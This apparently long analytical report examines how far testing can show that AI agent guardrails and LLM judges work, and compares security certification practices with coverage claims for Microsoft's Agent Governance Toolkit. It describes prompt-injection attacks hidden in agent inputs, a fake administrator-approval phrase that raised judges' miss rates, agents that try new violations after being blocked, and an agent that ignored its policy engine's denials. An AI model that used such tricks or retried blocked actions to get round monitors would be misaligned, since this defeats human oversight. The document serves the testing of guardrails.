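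Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out and that its faults are present from the start. Failures appear random because the environment supplies varying inputs, some of which trigger a fault. Holding the inputs and configuration constant in a test removes most of that variation. Littlewood and Strigini add that a program's reliability can differ greatly between sites, and that they knew of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

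Some faults do vary between runs. The Cursor bug, in which the host could miss a fast hook's denial, depended on timing. If 2% of denials were lost (an invented figure), a single run would probably miss the bug, while 149 runs would have a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. The runs would need to include concurrent tool calls, which made the bug more likely.

With a limited budget, it makes sense to run each path and configuration once before repeating any. Repetition is more useful for timing faults, guardrails that depend on a network service, and anything that involves a language model.

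### Related scenarios as clusters

Tests of language models usually repeat each scenario several times, and these repeats are seldom independent. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with repeated attacks. In auto mode, a model reviews tool calls and blocks risky ones so that Claude Code does not have to ask the user. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, hid 72 attacks in content the agent would read and tried each one 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

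If the 720 attempts on each model were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.42%. But if an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, ten attempts at the same scenario provide little more information than one. Counting each scenario as one observation leaves 72 observations and raises the upper limit to 4.1%.

The truth probably lies in between, depending on how similar the repeats are. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the repeats are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For ten repeats per scenario:

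```
effective number of runs = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)
```

If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 720 attempts would count as about 131 independent attempts and the limit would be 2.3%. ρ can't be estimated from a series without failures, because every run has the same result, so it is safer to count the 72 scenarios instead of the attempts. Even 72 may be too many, because the scenarios could be related, for instance if several use the same trick.

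Comparisons need the same care, as in Millstone and colleagues' estimate that weighted each scenario equally.

Another limitation of the Trajectory Labs result is that it is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because auto mode had very little left to block. Without additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about once in 1,100 attempts. The zero success rate with auto mode is still good evidence about the model and the guardrail together.

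### When a model is the judge

A script that compares paths usually gives the same answer each time. A guardrail that uses a language model to judge actions will miss some dangerous ones and block some harmless ones, and both error rates can be measured. Making the guardrail stricter reduces the misses but blocks more harmless actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows the size of this trade-off. A fast filter first answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reasons in writing about the same information and can allow the action.

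| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage eliminated about 810 false blocks in 10,000 calls, but the share of real dangerous actions that got through more than doubled, to 17%. Anthropic calls this figure "the honest number", but it is imprecise. Nine misses in 52 cases would give 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

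The miss rate also depends on the test set, so a rate reported without its test set is of little use. In a later study, auto mode missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands (11%). Against attacks designed by the safety organisation Apollo Research, it missed 12% before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

A developer might want to limit the miss rate in advance and accept whatever false blocks result. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines conformal calibration as a way to do this. The judge gives each action a risk score, and the guardrail blocks actions that score at or above a threshold. To keep the miss rate within a target δ, the developer has the judge score *n* known violations and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down. If *k* is zero, the guardrail has to block every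 action.

With a target of 5%, *k* is zero unless there are at least 19 known violations. Ray's calibration sets had only 17 or 18, so all 23 judges he tested could meet the target only by blocking every action. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. These rates come from written instructions rather than complete tool calls, so they may not apply to a working agent. The guarantee also requires future violations to resemble the ones used for calibration. When Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's approval and kept the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

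Adding another judge helps less than you would expect from multiplying the judges' miss rates. Two judges that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would both miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same actions. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem for programs written by separate teams to do the same job. Such programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, and in experiments, using several of them improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures were independent.

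### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Offline scores are also limited because they come from a fixed list of actions, whereas an agent whose action is blocked may try something else.

Ray uses two simple systems to prove that an agent's response to a block matters. The agents behave identically when nothing blocks them, and the judge is equally accurate in both systems. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. If the judge misses 10% of violations, for example, the first system lets a violation through 10% of the time and the second 19%, because its agent tries again after a block. Offline scores and recordings of unguarded agents are the same for both systems, so no analysis of that data can distinguish them.

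In auto mode, the host returns each denial to the agent with a reason, and stops the agent or calls in a person after three denials in a row. If the judge missed 17% of dangerous actions, independently each time, an agent that kept trying would get one through within three attempts 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). This figure illustrates how errors accumulate and is not an estimate for auto mode, because auto mode also tells the agent not to work around a denial, and repeated attempts would hardly be independent.

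Ray also ran a small agent with and without a judge, on tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark that contained hidden attacks. He tried two judges, with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

| Judge | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded (of 949) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

On an offline set of 60 labelled actions, the larger judge scored a forbidden action higher than a harmless one about 98% of the time, compared with 92% for the smaller judge. In the running agent, however, the smaller judge prevented more attacks, largely because its threshold blocked most calls. This isn't a fair comparison of the two models because their thresholds differed, but it shows that an offline ranking can be a poor guide to how many attacks a judge will prevent in a running agent.

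In 560 of the 949 episodes, no attack succeeded even without a judge, so these episodes could be used to measure the downsides of blocking but not its benefit. Ray therefore repeated the other 389 and compared each episode with and without a judge. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it.

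Some attacks succeeded only with a judge in place. Ray attributes these to blocking, which can make the agent take a different route. Some may have succeeded by chance, because the unguarded agent's total changed from 45 to 38 between the two sets of runs. Repeating the unguarded condition several times would help separate the two explanations.

Agents also differ in how they respond to a denial. Sankar and colleagues found that LeanGuard, with explanations for its denials, raised one model's task success by 4.4 percentage points and lowered another's by 6.5. A result with one agent may therefore not hold for another, even with the same guardrail.

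### How often to repeat a test

A guardrail that works today can break next week without anyone noticing. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment, has a formula for such unnoticed failures. It was developed for devices such as emergency shutdown valves, which are usually idle and may be stuck for months before someone needs them.

Suppose such hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and a test every *T* weeks finds and repairs them all. On average, a failure happens halfway between two tests and leaves the device broken for *T*/2 weeks. The average share of time without protection is therefore about λ*T*/2, which engineers call the average probability of failure on demand.

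Real tests miss some failures. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector on an offshore platform, which nobody would test by starting a fire (*Testing and Maintenance*). Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, therefore divide the failures into those that the regular test can find and those that remain until a more thorough one:

```
average failure on demand  ≈  C·λ·T1/2  +  (1 − C)·λ·T2/2
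```

- *C* is the coverage, the share of hidden failures that the regular test can find.
- λ is the rate at which hidden failures occur.
- *T1* is the time between regular tests.
- *T2* is the time between thorough tests, which find everything else.

In an invented example, a guardrail has λ = 0.002 per week, or about one hidden failure in ten years of use. Ana runs a short test every week (*T1* = 1) and a thorough one every year (*T2* = 52).

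| Coverage of the weekly test | Failures it can find | Failures it misses | Total | Unprotected time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.52% | 0.6% | About 2 days |
| C = 0.5 | 0.05% | 2.60% | 2.65% | About 10 days |

Nearly all the risk comes from failures that the weekly test misses. Even hourly testing would leave the total above 0.52% in the first case and 2.6% in the second. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), shows the same limit for a valve. Testing part of the valve's movement every three months reduces its average failure probability from 3.2% to 1.5%, but no amount of partial testing could bring it below 1.4%.

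A weekly live test should have higher coverage than weekly sample requests to the script, because it can also find a hook that no longer loads or starts. Nobody appears to have measured either coverage for an agent guardrail, so 0.5 and 0.9 may not be typical. A developer could estimate both coverages by introducing known faults, recording which ones each test detects, and weighting the faults by how often they occur in practice.

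The formula is an approximation for small values of λ*T*. It also assumes that repairs are perfect, that repair time is negligible, and that tests cause no new failures. HSE restricts it to equipment that faces a demand no more than about once a year and is tested much more often than demands occur. An agent guardrail may face several demands a day. The formula can still give the share of time without protection, but the harm adds up when demands are frequent. At ten demands a week, also an invented figure, 0.6% would mean about three unblocked actions a year and 2.65% about fourteen. These would tend to come in bursts, since a guardrail that has stopped working lets everything through until someone notices.

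The least realistic assumption is that guardrails break at a constant rate, because they often break when someone updates the host or edits a settings file. The formula also leaves out faults present from the start and dangerous actions that a judge misses even when it is working normally. If a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions, reducing the unprotected time from 2.65% to 0.6% would lower the overall failure rate only from about 19% to 17.5%.

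### How low a failure rate can testing establish?

Most users can afford enough runs to establish a limit of 1% or 0.1%. At the price of Aliabadi's replays, about 12 cents each, 299 runs with a real model would cost roughly $35 and 2,995 runs about $350. Much lower rates are impractical to establish by testing, as two papers from 1993 showed for systems in aircraft and nuclear plants.

Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because the remaining faults appear less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite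 data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

They also calculated what a period without failures is worth to someone with no other evidence. After a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

The chance of no failure in another period of the same length is one half. A similar calculation applies to separate demands. If Ana starts by considering every failure rate equally likely and sees 299 demands blocked, the chance that the next 299 will all be blocked is also about one half.

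Other evidence, such as a simple design or a formal proof, can justify a more favourable starting point. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but argue that the gain is usually modest. They also point out that a proof applies to a description of the system, which may differ from the system itself. An observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will typically run for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed it already.

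Butler and Finelli identified one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, even their one-in-a-billion requirement would need only about 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because flight controls process many inputs a second. Guardrails are closer to the exception. Suppose a guardrail is called on once a day and should have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a year. Showing this would take about 1.1 million runs without a failure. With a scripted model and five seconds per run, 100 containers could finish in about 15 hours. With a real model at Aliabadi's price, the same number of runs would cost around $130,000.

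Even a million runs would support the claim only if they were independent and resembled real demands on the guardrail. Runs that repeat the same deletion aren't independent, so a million of them form a single cluster. A program that generates variations may miss the ones a real agent would produce.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They observed that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but rejected the idea that their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence required. They wrote that as the number of runs grows, doubts about the test equipment and the method for judging each result become more important than the statistics. In Ana's case, one mistake in the script that checks the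 folder could make all 1.1 million runs look clean.

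## How do other fields separate claimed from verified protection?

Buyers of security products usually can't repeat the tests behind a seller's claims, so several fields have developed rules about who does the testing and what a seller may say afterwards. Cryptography has the strictest wording.

### Algorithms, modules and the products around them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian government run two validation programmes for cryptography. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP) checks whether an implementation of an algorithm produces the right outputs. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) checks the module that contains the algorithm, such as a smart card or a software library, against the FIPS 140-3 standard.

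The algorithm check closely resembles a conformance test. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes it as entirely "black-box", because NIST never receives the implementation. The tester tells a NIST server what the implementation supports, such as the message lengths it accepts. The server generates suitable inputs, and the tester runs the implementation on them and returns the outputs for the server to check. Anyone can use a free demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the one that leads to a certificate.

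These tests find faults. *Commercial Assurance of Cryptography in North America*, by atsec, a company that runs such a laboratory, cites NIST statistics in which close to 26% of the tested algorithms had errors. Developers then corrected those errors.

Validated algorithms do not make a validated module. An accredited laboratory also has to test the module, and CMVP staff verify the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate number. NIST separates this from a seller's own opinion, and NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* adds a third wording for products that contain someone else's module:

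| What the seller says | What it means |
|---|---|
| "FIPS 140-3 compliant" | The seller believes the product meets the standard |
| "FIPS 140-3 Inside", with a certificate number | The product contains a validated module |
| "FIPS 140-3 validated", with a certificate number | A laboratory tested this module and the CMVP verified the testing |

NIST's guidance is slightly inconsistent, because one of its FAQ answers mentions "compliant" and "Inside" together, as if a seller could use both without validation. The difference between the two terms matters to federal agencies because NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection.

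A product labeled "Inside" contains a validated cryptographic module, and it is the closest match to a well-tested guardrail in an untested host. NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly, because validation does not cover this. The product could still send some of its data unencrypted.

Each public entry states the version that the laboratory tested and, where applicable, the operating environment. But the seller writes the module's description, and NIST's *Validated Modules* warns that nobody has verified it. A certificate can also carry restrictions. Under one restriction that NIST (2016) lists, a module's approved mode must not use protocols such as TLS, which secures web traffic, if the CAVP has not validated the function that derives their keys.

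A validated module stays on the active list for five years and then becomes "historical", meaning its documents may no longer reflect current guidance. Federal agencies should not put historical modules in new systems, though they may accept the risk of keeping them in existing ones. NIST separates these old validations from "revoked" ones, which it has withdrawn and which sellers may no longer cite.

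If someone reports a specific technical problem with a validated module, the laboratory and the CMVP investigate and can remove the module from the active list. NIST also examines how the laboratory tested the module. This thorough process takes time, and in 2020 NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reported a "significant backlog".

### Audits at a date and over a period

A company that stores customers' data may be asked for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines the company's safeguards and procedures, known as controls. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

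An auditor's report on a company's controls separates the company's claims from the auditor's findings. According to the Journal of Accountancy, management first asserts in writing that its description of the system is fair and its controls are suitably designed. The auditor then gives a separate opinion on the same points. Some reports also cover whether the controls worked in practice, and these must describe the auditor's tests and their results.

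*Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, explains that a Type 1 report covers the design and implementation of controls at one point in time. A Type 2 report also covers how well the controls operated over a period, typically 6 to 18 months. A seller with only a Type 1 report can truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report, so a buyer has to ask which type it is.

Even a Type 2 report covers only the controls the company set up to meet its own commitments. KPMG adds that the report identifies deviations from the controls' intended design, so a buyer can learn more from reading the results than from knowing that a report exists. Suppose Ana's employer lists "every developer has the deletion hook installed" as a control. An auditor could confirm this on every laptop for a year without anyone attempting a forbidden deletion.

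The quality of the audits is also in dispute. A press release, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), compares the SOC 2 market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint has a commercial interest in the subject, and its warning doesn't show how many reports are unreliable. But SOC 2 auditing does have fewer safeguards than cryptographic validation. Sellers pay their assessors in both systems, but in cryptographic validation the CMVP then verifies the laboratory's work on every module.

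Accountants are also moving into AI. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

### Reading, asking and testing

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and its companion SP 800-53A explains how to assess them. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* states that these assessments are meant to find out whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

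A control can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. If Ana's script and settings are right, she has implemented the hook correctly. If the host runs the hook and acts on its result, the hook operates as intended. But if the agent then deletes the archive with a Python program, the hook has not produced the desired outcome.

Assessors have three methods, which *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, an unofficial set of notes on the standard, lists as examine, interview and test. For Ana's hook they would work like this:

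- To examine it, the assessor reads the script, the settings file and any written policy.
- To interview Ana, the assessor asks how she installed the hook and what she does after an update.
- To test it, the assessor attempts a forbidden deletion and compares what happens with what should happen.

If a space in a folder name kept the hook from starting, as in issue 81458, the first two methods could easily miss the fault. The settings would list the hook, and Ana would honestly say that it was on. An assessment is therefore hard to interpret unless the assessor records which methods they used. The standard also lets assessors vary how deeply they look and how much of the system they cover.

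The organisation or an independent party can carry out an SP 800-53A assessment. SP 800-53A supplies procedures and does not give sellers a product label comparable to a FIPS certificate. Its main weakness is that people can follow the procedures without learning much. When NIST published a draft of the current revision, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it warned that assessments are not about checklists or "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits".

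Testing every control by hand is also slow, but in a later draft on automating this work, NIST calls automation "desired but not easily achieved" because organisations' systems are so large and complex.

### What a filled-in coverage chart means

Sellers of intrusion detection products often describe their products using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour from the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under the attacker's goals, called tactics. A seller can display the techniques as a chart and fill in each one that its product has a rule to detect.

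The seller's own analysts usually decide which technique a rule belongs to, and they can mark a technique as covered without running an attack on a live system. The chart therefore shows claimed coverage, but buyers often treat it as more than a claim. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024), a company that assesses cyber risk said its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

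To find out what such percentages mean, the researchers collected the rules of three commercial products in October 2022 and compared the rules' labels with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. They left out rules that the vendors had marked as outdated or unfinished.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with a technique label | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
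| Techniques with a high-risk rule | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

The last row counts only rules that the seller itself rated as high or critical risk. Security staff are less likely to act on alerts from lower-rated rules, so about half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage may be of little practical use. A fourth set of rules, which volunteers write for the open-source project Sigma, had the highest coverage, at 79% of the techniques, but unlike the others it may lack uniform quality checks.

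One rule is enough to fill in a square, and about one in ten techniques had only one rule. For example, one Elastic rule checks for email traffic on network port 26, and Elastic labeled it with the technique of smuggling data out by an unusual route. An attacker could smuggle data out by many other unusual routes without triggering that rule.

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and concluded that many were unsuitable for such products. For 21 of them, the suggested detection methods were ineffective, often because they would cause many false alarms. Others take place outside the customer's computers, such as reading a company's social media pages. To cover every technique on the chart, a seller would have to add poor rules, which could make its product worse.

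The labels were also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that were named in the rules of at least two of the products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared any technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one of the 37. Elastic and Splunk, for example, had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of `nslookup`, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic classed the behaviour as controlling the victim's machine, while Splunk classed it as stealing data. Both labels were reasonable, but the two products' charts would show different coverage for almost the same protection.

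The study compared labels and ran no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the products would miss. A product may also catch a named threat with a general rule that doesn't mention that threat. The findings are strong evidence against using the percentage to measure security, and MITRE also discourages this use in its guidance.

### Detecting an attack and blocking it

MITRE also tests products directly. Sellers volunteer to take part, and MITRE's staff imitate known attackers inside a test network. In one round with 11 sellers, they imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group (MITRE, 2025). MITRE assessed detection separately from protection, which means blocking the attack.

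MITRE's 2024 round scored protection as either "None" or "Blocked", according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*. MITRE also recorded how far the attack got before the product stopped it. In the detection tests, vendors could change their settings and repeat a step on an extra day, but the published result then carried a mark. Without the mark, readers could not tell how the product had performed before the change.

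Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes the 2025 round, which had two detection tests and seven protection tests. One of the seven contained only harmless activity, so every block in it was a mistake. Products from three vendors, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked something in that test. MITRE dropped another test because legitimate administrative work looked too much like the attack.

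Sophos advertises "100% detection" in this round, basing the claim on its product's detection of all 90 of the attackers' smaller steps. This is compatible with Forrester's account, because a product can detect every malicious step and still block harmless work. The figure also does not measure how many attacks the product stopped. MITRE publishes the full results but does not rank products or decide which outcomes matter most, so sellers can advertise whichever figure suits them. Forrester adds that many security staff struggle to interpret the data, and that sellers entered different combinations of their products, which makes comparison harder.

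Voluntary testing also depends on sellers continuing to take part. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of sellers in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. SC Media's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations results bared* attributes their withdrawal to the resources the tests required. MITRE's technology chief conceded that the team does not always get the difficulty of the tests right.

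Some large sellers have since joined a programme run by the British company SE Labs, which expects to publish results in January 2027. The programme distinguishes between a product that detects an attack, one that interrupts it before serious harm is possible, and one that detects it but lets the attacker continue. The browser agent Skyvern failed in the third way, because it did not act on its own policy engine's denials.

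### Common devices and their limits

The four practices developed separately but use similar devices to keep a weak claim from passing as a strong one:

| Practice | Who checks | What the result applies to | Time covered | Weaker claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 validation | Accredited laboratory, then the CMVP | A named version and environment | Five years on the active list | "Compliant" |
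| SOC 2 | Outside accountant | The system that management describes | A date or a period | Management's assertion, or a Type 1 report |
| SP 800-53A | The organisation or an outside assessor | One organisation's installed controls | The time of the assessment | Examined but not tested |
| ATT&CK evaluations | MITRE | The products and settings entered | One test round | Detected but not blocked |

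An ATT&CK coverage chart on its own has almost none of these devices. The seller labels its own coverage, and a filled-in square looks the same whether or not anyone has tried the attack.

The comparison with agent guardrails fails first because agent software changes so quickly. Claude Code went from version 2.1.83 in March 2026 to at least 2.1.314 by early December, and several updates changed which actions a hook covers. A certificate tied to one version would be out of date within days, and a five-year certificate would cover hundreds of untested versions. A Type 2 audit has a similar problem, because it describes a past period and the host may update itself the day after that period ends.

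A guardrail's boundary is also harder to define than a cryptographic module's. A validated module keeps its certificate when a seller includes it in a product, as long as the seller does not alter the module. But whether a guardrail blocks an action also depends on the host, settings and model around it, so a certificate for the guardrail alone would leave out much of what determines the result.

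The correct result is also less clear for an agent guardrail than for encryption. For a given input and key, most encryption algorithms have one right output, which a server can check, but whether an agent may delete a folder depends on what its user wants.

NIST's algorithm server can generate and check new tests far faster than an auditor could visit a company, so a similar automated service could keep up with frequent guardrail releases. But NIST's server checks only the outputs that a tester sends back. A service for guardrails would also need access to a running host and an independent way to check whether the forbidden effect had occurred.

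## How should AI safety tools report their coverage?

Without an outside service that can test guardrails in running hosts, users depend on what developers publish about their own tools, typically a list of the risks each tool covers and a count of its tests. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source guardrail packages released in April 2026, is a useful example because Microsoft has published the toolkit's specifications and a list of its limitations alongside its claims.

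### What "covers all ten risks" means

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit sits between an agent and its tools, compares each proposed action with a policy, and allows or denies it. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, released a list of ten risks for AI agents. One is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presents the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks.

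A table in Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE* lists every risk as "Covered" and names a component for each. "Covered" means that the toolkit includes a component meant to address the risk, even if no one has seen it stop an attack. For supply-chain risks, such as a compromised plugin, the component is a written specification for recording where models, data and software came from.

Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* is a second mapping, with eleven risks. It rates coverage as "Full" for eight of them and "Partial" for three. The first mapping lists the same three as covered:

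| Risk | First mapping | Second mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised plugins and other supplies | Covered by records of models, data and software | Partial, with no software inventory or scan for vulnerable components |
| Poisoned memory | Covered by access rules and cross-checks between models | Partial, with no sandbox for the agent's memory |
| Misplaced human trust in the agent | Covered by approval workflows | Partial, with no built-in approval workflow |

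Microsoft's *Compliance*, an index of all such mappings, names the second mapping as canonical. Someone who read only the first mapping could reasonably expect the toolkit to ask a person before a dangerous action.

"Full" coverage doesn't mean tested live either. The second mapping cites only source files and rules for a static reviewer, a program that examines code without running it. For unexpected code execution, it cites only a reviewer rule that flags an unsafe way of loading data. Such a rule can warn a developer but can't stop a running agent.

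Goal hijacking also has "Full" coverage, because the toolkit searches incoming messages for blocked text patterns. However, Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads), which the first mapping lists as a way to hijack an agent's goal.

The toolkit can still deny a forbidden action that a hijacked agent attempts, so the claim has some basis. But Microsoft also points out that if the policy lets an agent read a database and send Slack messages, the agent could post the customer list in a public channel, because both actions are permitted.

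Other developers use the same words differently. Aegis, another policy tool, also looks for prompt injection with text patterns, but its mapping lists coverage of goal hijacking as only "Partial". In *Security Coverage*, HUMMBL advertises "10/10 Risks Covered" next to a count of 927 tests. For goal hijacking, it links to a kill switch with 27 tests. A buyer can't rank the three tools by these labels, because each developer chose its own definitions.

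Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* is more informative because, for each risk, it separates what the product contributes from what the customer's own architecture must handle. For a guardrail, the customer's share includes much of what the host has to do.

### What the toolkit's tests exercise

Microsoft reported more than 9,500 tests at the April launch, while its *Testing Guide* mentions more than 6,100. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside summary of version 3.7.0, reports more than 13,000 tests and says that 992 conformance tests correspond to ten formal specifications. Users can't tell from these totals which of the six links the tests reach, so the specifications are a better guide.

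The toolkit connects to agent frameworks (software libraries for building hosts) through code called adapters. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025) lists 16 things that an adapter's conformance tests must cover, including denials for several reasons, settings validation, and warnings about outdated functions. The list does not include a test in which a real framework receives a denial and withholds the tool call. Developers may test this anyway, since the list is a minimum.

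The omission matters because the adapters act at different times:

- The recommended adapter for LangChain wraps each tool call, so it can deny the call before the tool runs.
- The recommended adapter for smolagents checks a step's tool calls after the agent has finished the step. By then, a deletion in that step would normally have happened. An older method that Microsoft is phasing out wraps the tools themselves.
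- The adapter for AutoGen skips its tool-specific checks if it can't import the message type that carries tool calls. It then only scans the text.

An adapter for any of these frameworks could return the correct decision on a sample request, but only a live test would show whether the decision came in time.

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the component that decides whether to allow an agent's actions, requires the engine to deny an action if an unexpected error interrupts the evaluation. But if nobody has loaded a policy, the engine must allow every action. An engine that started without its policy files would therefore let an agent delete a user's archive and still conform to the specification.

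The specification also has two rules for errors from an outside policy service. If communication with the service causes an unhandled exception, the engine must deny the action. If the service instead returns a result marked as an error, the engine must skip that service and try the next. When every service returns an error, the engine applies the policy's default action, which is "allow" unless someone has changed it. A report therefore has to state which failures lead to which result, because "fails closed" doesn't fully describe this behaviour.

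### What a conformance claim establishes

According to Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, developers can use a conformance claim to answer buyers and auditors who ask for proof that an agent was governed. A developer who claims conformance asserts, among other things, that the implementation intercepts agent actions before they run. Even at the lowest of three levels, the first requirement is that every tool call passes through the guardrail and no path bypasses it. This property, called complete mediation, depends on the host as well as the toolkit.

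Microsoft cites section 10 of the policy engine specification for this requirement. In the draft of 16 May 2026, that section defines the format of requests and replies and the order of the checks but does not contain the rule, and neither does the draft's list of minimum requirements.

To register a claim, developers run the conformance tests themselves and provide a link to the results. They also name a contact, accept a process for reporting vulnerabilities, and have at least one deployment, which can be an evaluation. They do not have to attempt a forbidden action in that deployment. The highest level also requires evidence of secure hardware and a sample log with at least one action that the guardrail escalated or deferred. That log entry would show that the guardrail ran and made a decision, but not what happened to the action.

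Microsoft also lists some versions of the toolkit at levels that their listed tests only partly cover. The middle level covers six specifications, but Microsoft lists the .NET version at this level with conformance tests for two of them, and the TypeScript version with tests for three.

A similar loss of detail occurs in Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), which uses a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The assessment records results such as "5/5 requirements met (1 partial)". The conformance page gives an overall result of 25 out of 25, although at least five of those requirements were only partly met.

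### What Microsoft discloses

Microsoft documents many of the facts needed to interpret these claims. It labels its mappings as internal self-assessments and asks users to report any control that does not work as claimed. In the limitations file, Microsoft explains that the audit log records what the agent attempted and what the toolkit decided, but does not verify the result. It also explains there that if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load a policy, the dashboard shows "governed" while the toolkit enforces nothing.

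The same file gives separate speeds for one component and for the whole system. Microsoft advertises policy decisions in under 0.1 milliseconds, which is the full overhead for a single agent in a single process. When agents on different machines communicate, Microsoft tells users to expect 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction. A coverage claim similarly needs to distinguish between making the correct decision and actually blocking the action.

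In its second OWASP mapping, Microsoft also reports that two incidents came from placeholder functions in code that was supposed to verify whether one agent could trust another. The functions contained only `return True`, so they approved everything. A test that used only trustworthy agents would have passed.

Microsoft plans to add a dashboard indicator that shows whether enforcement is actually in effect, and checks on the outside world after an action. Future audit logs would record each outcome as succeeded, failed or unknown. These features would provide much of the evidence that the current logs lack.

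The toolkit also comes with a live demonstration, in which a user follows the Microsoft guide to connect a real model and run four scenarios, including one where the agent tries a blocked tool. An optional fifth scenario adds attacks, such as calling a blocked tool by another name. According to the guide, the user should look for "BLOCKED" messages and audit log entries. To make this a live end-to-end test, the user would also have to check the target of each action and repeat the run with the toolkit off.

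*Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, which describes the policy layer for version 5.0 of the Agent Governance Toolkit, states that the policy layer returns a verdict and the host has to enforce it. If the policy layer fails, it returns "deny". The Python package's basic check evaluates one case that should be allowed and one that should be denied. This can reveal a broken package, but not a host that ignores the verdict.

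In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the consultancy Rubinlake praises the toolkit's limitations file as unusually candid. Rubinlake also notes that the toolkit is still a public preview and that an independent team has published 15 ways around it, and says it found no production deployments to cite. The candour is valuable, but a user has to combine several documents to learn what a word such as "Covered" leaves out.

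### Two papers that label their evidence

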